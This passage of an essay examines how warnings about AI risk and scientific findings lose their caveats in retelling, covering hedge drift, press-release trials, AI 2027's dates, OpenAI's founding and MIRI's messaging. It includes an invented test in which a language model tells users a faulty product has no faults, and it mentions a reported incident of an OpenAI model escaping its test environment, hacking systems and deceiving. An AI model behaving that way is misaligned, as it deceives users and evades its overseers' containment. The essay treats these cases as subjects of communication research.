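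Results so far are modest. According to *Building sustainable momentum*, a 2026 progress report from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Centre's social media following grew by 15 percent in 2025. Its communications staff grew from one to three, short of its target of seven, and its efforts to improve the movement's image among outsiders had not yet had much effect. It now hopes for "breakthrough media moments". The Centre's undated *Models of Community Building* still includes the fidelity model and advises against spreading ideas through the mass media, but it also recommends thinking about how to keep nuance on any platform, which is compatible with the new strategy.

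The Centre's admission is only weak evidence that its earlier silence did harm. FTX was a real scandal rather than a garbled idea, and an official account could not have prevented it. Surveys in early 2025 also found that most people who knew of effective altruism viewed it favourably.

### Hedge drift

Schubert blames authors as well as journalists for lost caveats. He argues that scientists often seem to include caveats so that they can deny responsibility for misreadings, rather than to prevent them. Some may even welcome hedge drift, because other people then spread the bold claim while the author only has to defend the careful one. Schubert thinks doing nothing about the drift comes close to intellectual dishonesty, since authors can predict it and could easily reduce it.

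He recommends that writers state in the abstract how far their conclusions depend on particular assumptions, explicitly warn readers against hedge drift, and avoid eye-catching titles that leave out the hedges.

One commenter objected that the advice relies on scientists giving up visibility for the common good, and that appeals for such sacrifices have a poor record. The commenter also feared that journalists would ignore the careful papers and pick the bold ones, which might also be worse science. Schubert agreed that such norms can handicap conscientious people. He had meant to show people how to reduce hedge drift if they wanted to, and thought that making them want to was probably harder. Another commenter suggested a compromise, a title that names the subject without stating a finding, such as "Studying the relationship of X and Y".

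Some evidence suggests that a profession can become more careful without each member having to make a sacrifice alone. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* compared press releases from before and after a widely discussed study of exaggeration. The share that overstated a causal claim fell from 28 percent in early 2014 to 13 percent in early 2015. But the share had been 19 percent in 2011, so the 2014 figure may just have been unusually high.

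The fear that journalists prefer bold claims is easier to test. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. They suggested changes to each release shortly before it went out. For some releases, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, for example by changing wine "increases" cancer risk to "may increase" if the study had found only a correlation. For others, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant change of wording. The press offices could refuse any suggestion.

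Matching the claims to the evidence made no difference to coverage, and 55 percent of releases made the news either way. Of the releases assigned an added statement, 53 percent made the news, compared with 56 percent of the others, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

These results are less reassuring than they look, because many control releases were already careful. Among releases on observational studies, the main claim matched the evidence in 91 percent of those where the researchers had suggested changes and 82 percent of those where they had not. Even if careful wording cut the chance of coverage by 20 percentage points, this 9-point difference would lower coverage by less than 2 points, which would barely have shown up. The added statements allowed a better test, since they appeared in 40 percent of the releases assigned them and 17 percent of the rest, a difference of 23 points.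 If the 3-point gap in coverage were real, a statement would reduce the chance of coverage by about 13 points (3 divided by 0.23).

Adams and colleagues also compared the releases as issued, and found that 66 percent of those with a statement about causality were covered, against 52 percent of those without. Sumner and colleagues had found coverage of 63 percent for causal claims with caveats and 47 percent for those without. Neither comparison was randomised, but in a separate experiment with a mock newsroom, caveats had no effect on which press releases journalism students thought newsworthy.

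This evidence counts against the commenter's prediction, though it doesn't rule out a moderate penalty. Most releases in the trial were already cautious, which is roughly the situation the commenter feared, and the bold minority gained no visible advantage. Press officers also proved willing to change. Explicit caveats appeared in under 10 percent of releases on observational studies in 2014 and 2015, but in over 30 percent of the trial's drafts before the researchers suggested anything.

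Hedging does seem to lose readers on social media. Stavrova and colleagues used a language model to score how uncertain each tweet sounded. For the same user, tweets that scored one standard deviation more uncertain got about 4 percent fewer retweets. If that difference recurred over ten rounds of sharing, a hedged version would have about two thirds as many copies as an unhedged one.

The team also ran an experiment in which 292 people read confident and uncertain versions of ten messages. Participants were somewhat less willing to share the uncertain versions. But ChatGPT wrote both versions, and both were extreme. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic works or "suggests" that it "might potentially" work. The experiment therefore compared overclaiming with heavy hedging, and a plain, accurate sentence would probably fall somewhere between them.

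### An invented case

Suppose a safety team runs a language model through an artificial sales test 500 times. The team gives the model a document describing a product's faults and instructs it to sell the product. In 60 runs, or 12 percent, the model tells the user that the product has no faults.

The team starts by considering potency and rarity. Other researchers have already caught models deceiving people in tests, so the general idea is not rare. The figure is new, however, and "AI lies to users 12 percent of the time" would be short, alarming and wrong, so the team has enough reason to think about the wording. Withholding the result would keep it from every reader, and another team may soon run a similar test and describe it less carefully. Telling the model's developer first would delay publication by only a few weeks. The team could leave out its exact prompts if they would help someone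 make models deceive people, but it should still describe the test.

A good title is "Deception under sales pressure: a language model in an artificial test", which describes the setting precisely and has no number for anyone to quote out of context. "AI model lies to users 12% of the time" is unsuitable. "AI models may deceive users" sounds more careful but is not much better, because it casts doubt on something the team observed and doesn't mention that the test was artificial.

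This title might not reduce journalists' interest at all. On social media, the findings of Stavrova and colleagues suggest it would lose at most roughly 18 percent of retweets. The two sets of messages in their experiment differed by 1.87 points on a seven-point scale of uncertainty, and each additional point was associated with about 10 percent fewer retweets in the field data. The proposed title should lose fewer than that, since it is narrow but not hesitant.

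The summary sentence could read: "In 60 of 500 runs of an artificial sales test, the model told users that a faulty product had no faults; the test does not show how often it deceives people in ordinary use." The limitation belongs in the main claim because journalists often drop separate caveats. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, when the main claim of a press release matched the evidence, so did the main claim in 67 percent of the news stories, compared with 39 percent when it did not. When a release included a statement about causality, only 20 percent of the stories included one. The team can still add Schubert's warning, asking readers not to quote 12 percent as the model's general rate of deception, but most retellings will probably omit it. The longer sentence may lose some hurried readers, though none of these studies measured how many.

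The choice of outlet affects reach far more. If a newspaper story would reach 500,000 people and a paper with a long accompanying post would reach 5,000, choosing the paper would lose 99 percent of the potential audience. If a fifth of the newspaper's readers took in the limitation, 100,000 people would understand the result and 400,000 would be misled. By the formula above, the story would be worth it only if each misled reader did less than a quarter as much harm as each informed reader did good. That could well be true if misled readers merely double-check what a chatbot tells them about a product, but it is less likely if the readers who matter are legislators who might write the figure into a law.

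With legislators in mind, the team would do best to publish the paper and the long post, and to put the title and summary sentence on its own social media accounts the same day, so that people who come across a garbled version can find the original. If a newspaper calls anyway, the team would do better to give the reporter the summary sentence and offer to check the headline than to refuse to talk, since the reporter can write the story without the team.

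## Arguments about AI risk as a test of the idea

In a post for Convergence Analysis, Aird describes newspapers turning an AI researcher's careful warning into a prediction of extinction, an example he admits is slightly hypothetical. The articles that get the most attention have headlines like "AI will cause extinction in next 20 years" and pictures of the Terminator, and they leave out the researcher's ideas for reducing the risk. More newspapers then publish this version, and people may end up with less respect for work on AI safety.

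This is a memetic downside risk only if the loss of respect comes from the change in the message. That is hard to establish, because many critics reject the careful version too. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering", and a *Washington Post* article that called the risk "purely hypothetical". Both objected to a view that researchers worried about AI do hold, so a faithful newspaper report would not have removed the objection.

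A stark warning can also win wide support without being distorted. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement. Some of those who disagreed did not believe AI would cause extinction, while many others thought different threats were more imminent.

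### AI 2027 and its dates

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Humanity survives in only one of its two endings. That month a column in The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), gave the main dates: a superhuman coder in early 2027, a superhuman AI researcher by mid-2027, and a superintelligent one in late 2027 or early 2028. The columnist kept the condition "if current trends hold".

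"AI 2027" suggests more certainty about the year than its authors had. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the year by which he gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving, was 2028. His co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. They set the story in 2027 because they considered it one of the most likely single years. A year can be among the most likely and still fall before the median, as the table shows with invented numbers.

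| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| 2030 | 8% | 63% |
| Later or never | 37% | |

Someone with these beliefs would name 2027 as the most likely year for AGI and still be 80 percent sure that it will not arrive that year. Their median is 2029. If a reporter compared the most likely year from one interview with the median from the next, the forecast would seem to have moved back two years even though the forecaster had not changed their mind.

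Several newspapers made this mistake in January 2026, after the team released a new forecasting model. The team replied in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which lists three kinds of error. Reports in the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Four outlets compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median-based figure from the new model. The same four mistook the model's default output, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view.

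The *Irish Examiner* reprinted the *Guardian* report as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. That headline kept the word "possible", but the article's opening sentence said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a "doomsayer". *Inc* said that an expert had "predicted AI would end humanity in 2027", which leaves out both the uncertainty and the ending in which people survive.

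The newspapers did have a real change to report. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that the team's forecasts had then become slightly shorter again. The team also admits that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It has since changed the model's default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. The scenario's title, a bare year, is the kind that Schubert's advice on hedge drift warns against.

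In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Lifland says that vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but that working through a detailed scenario is valuable even if that scenario is unlikely. A detailed scenario needs dates, but one reader in a forum discussion thought that a slightly later year than 2027 would have kept the scenario relevant for longer. A co-author answered that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, that changing a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work, and that how well the idea would spread had not been an explicit consideration.

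The message changed in the direction Aird expects, but most of the distortion happened in a single step, between the authors' website and the newsroom, which is evidence of mutation. Reprinting shows only that a report was copied, not that its errors helped it spread, so showing selection would require readership figures for the careful and careless reports.

There is also little evidence of harm so far. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), and in July 2026 Axios reported on the team's sequel before its release. The most damaging criticism didn't depend on a misreading either. One long critique of the forecasting model correctly stated that none of the authors had 2027 as a median, and Lifland later moved his median back by two years, partly because of corrections to the model.

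The same forum reader feared that if 2027 passes without a catastrophe, the public will decide that people who give such warnings are always wrong. This is the most plausible way for the lost caveats to do damage, but nobody can check whether it happened until 2028. If it did, the title would be partly to blame as well.

### Warnings that attracted builders

A more serious accusation is that people who warned about powerful AI helped to bring it about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind get funding when few people took the subject seriously, and been critical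 in the decision to start OpenAI.

OpenAI's early documents show that its founders had heard the warning. In February 2015, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, he told Elon Musk in an email later made public in a lawsuit that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI's launch announcement in December 2015 described both the benefits of human-level AI and the damage it could do if built or used incorrectly. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried about a competitive race that left no time for safety precautions, and promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

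The caution was part of the founders' reason for starting. If mutation had caused the harm, one would expect them to have dropped the caution and kept the promise of enormous power. They seem to have understood the warning fairly well but acted on it in a way Yudkowsky did not want. That makes the case mainly an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to something already known raises the risk. Clearer wording might not have helped, since someone who understands that a technology could decide humanity's future has a reason to want to control it.

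One part of the message did change. Yudkowsky argued that superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and that the safety problem should be solved before anyone built it. OpenAI's founders kept the first claim but concluded that responsible people should build superintelligence early. This version had an advantage among people who wanted to build AI, because it gave them a respectable reason to do so. It also fits the arms races on Shovelain and Gómez Emilsson's older list of tendencies, since every new laboratory founded to be the responsible one gives the others another competitor to worry about.

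The evidence for the accusation is weak. Altman's remark is one person's recollection, made in public about a prominent critic of his company, and it cannot show what would have happened otherwise. By 2015, Google had already bought DeepMind, and neural networks had been improving quickly for several years. Large companies would probably have invested heavily in AI even without Yudkowsky's writing. His warnings may still have brought particular people into the field sooner. Whether that did harm depends on whether OpenAI has made AI more or less dangerous overall, which is still disputed.

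### The case for speaking bluntly

MIRI, by contrast, concluded from the years of careful talk that it should say directly what it believed. Its staff thought audiences had grown numb to political posturing and could tell when someone was manipulating them. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

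Yudkowsky and Soares chose the title mainly because they think it is true. Schubert's advice is meant to stop a claim from becoming bolder than its author's beliefs, but a title such as "Possible risks from superintelligence" would have made the pair sound far less worried than they are. The title does leave out an important qualification. In the book, they make the claim about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding. Someone who knows only the title could think they consider safe superintelligence impossible in principle, which would make it pointless to pause and work out how to build it.

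The title also has a memetic advantage that may justify leaving out the qualification. If most people will pass on only a headline, an author can write one that they can repeat without distorting it. This title is six words long, conditional and undated. The headline in Aird's example is a flat prediction with a deadline, so it summarizes what Yudkowsky and Soares think less well than their own title does.

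Some critics of this approach share the underlying worry. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, accept that AI could cause human extinction but argue that saying so will not mobilise the public. They cite research on how people defend themselves against reminders of death, and conclude that a message as bold as the book's title catches people's attention but that most of the public is then likely to dismiss it. They add that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes scenarios like *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, and that nobody can relate a warning about AI takeover to personal experience.

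They would rather talk about jobs and children. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18 on six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This is good evidence about which subject to lead with when asking people to sign petitions. It can't show that warnings of extinction backfire, because some theme has to come last in a forced ranking, even if every message makes people more willing to act.

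A poll from 2026 supports part of their case. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27 percent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 percent of voters listed AI among their two most important issues. Belief in the danger has evidently spread much further than any urge to vote on it. (The title is itself a case of lost nuance, since someone can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first.)

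### Experiments on alarming messages

The largest experiments address the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three of them in 2024, with 10,800 participants in total, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not tone.

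The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms such as bias and job losses. In the second study, ratings of how much such harms would matter fell by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third, larger study, the same rating rose by 0.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

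This is strong evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers straight after they see a headline. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and governments, because participants can rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, while editors have limited space on the front page and regulators have limited staff.

The finding also lost some of its caution as Hoes and Gilardi passed it on themselves, with no journalist involved. In the body of the paper, they say they found no consistent evidence of a systematic distraction, but in the title they say there is none. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. In a social media post quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, she says people consistently put current threats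 ahead of "sci-fi doom".

Longer texts can shift opinions more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people a "doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about severe dangers from AI. On five-point scales, their average view of AI's effect on society fell from 2.25 to 1.85, and their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The packet probably contributed to the drop in confidence. The questions about testing were different before and after the reading, which could have produced a drop by itself, but confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points in four other groups that answered the same questions and read neutral explainers instead.

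The fall in confidence in testing is the more awkward result for anyone hoping to build support for safety work. A reader who thinks that AI is dangerous and that tests can't do much about it might demand stricter rules or might give up, and the experiment does not show which. The alarming newspaper articles Aird describes leave out strategies for reducing the risk, and the possibility that readers will give up is one reason to include them.

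Hou and colleagues gave 718 people neutral explainers that described AI either in human-like terms, such as a model that "thinks", or in drier ones, and found no clear difference in how readers' opinions changed. Participants also described a chatbot conversation in their own words before and after reading. The doomsday group used more human-like language afterwards. The researchers call this strong evidence of a change, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.67 and treat anything under 3 as inconclusive.

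People who hear the blunt argument at length do not seem to be put off by it. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event about the book. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering Kestin's questions and counterarguments before the audience joined in. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

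The survey had no control group, and one of the researchers was the speaker. More importantly, the audience had chosen to come. Before Soares spoke, 93 percent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a national poll in 2023. People put off by the title presumably stayed away, so the survey provides little evidence about whether the title backfires.

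Focus groups in the summer of 2026 give the most direct evidence on the Terminator. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had never heard of it, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to them.

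Participants in August brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other science fiction, possibly because the new script admitted that the risk sounded like Hollywood. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make an AI takeover seem like a matter for superheroes. In these groups the association did no obvious harm, and it may have helped people picture what the script described. However, Engagious does not report the number of participants. It also changed the incident and the remark about Hollywood at the same time, so it is impossible to say which change mattered more.

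These studies all measured people who got the message directly from the experimenters or the speaker. None measured what those people would tell a friend, or whether the friend would think less of AI safety researchers as a result, which is the harm in Aird's example. The triclosan chains suggest that the answer would depend on who retells the message, since speakers there tended to keep what fitted their existing views. A proper test would start some chains with the book's title and others with a hedged summary, let participants choose which of several versions to pass on, and ask the last person in each chain what the authors believe and how much that person trusts them.
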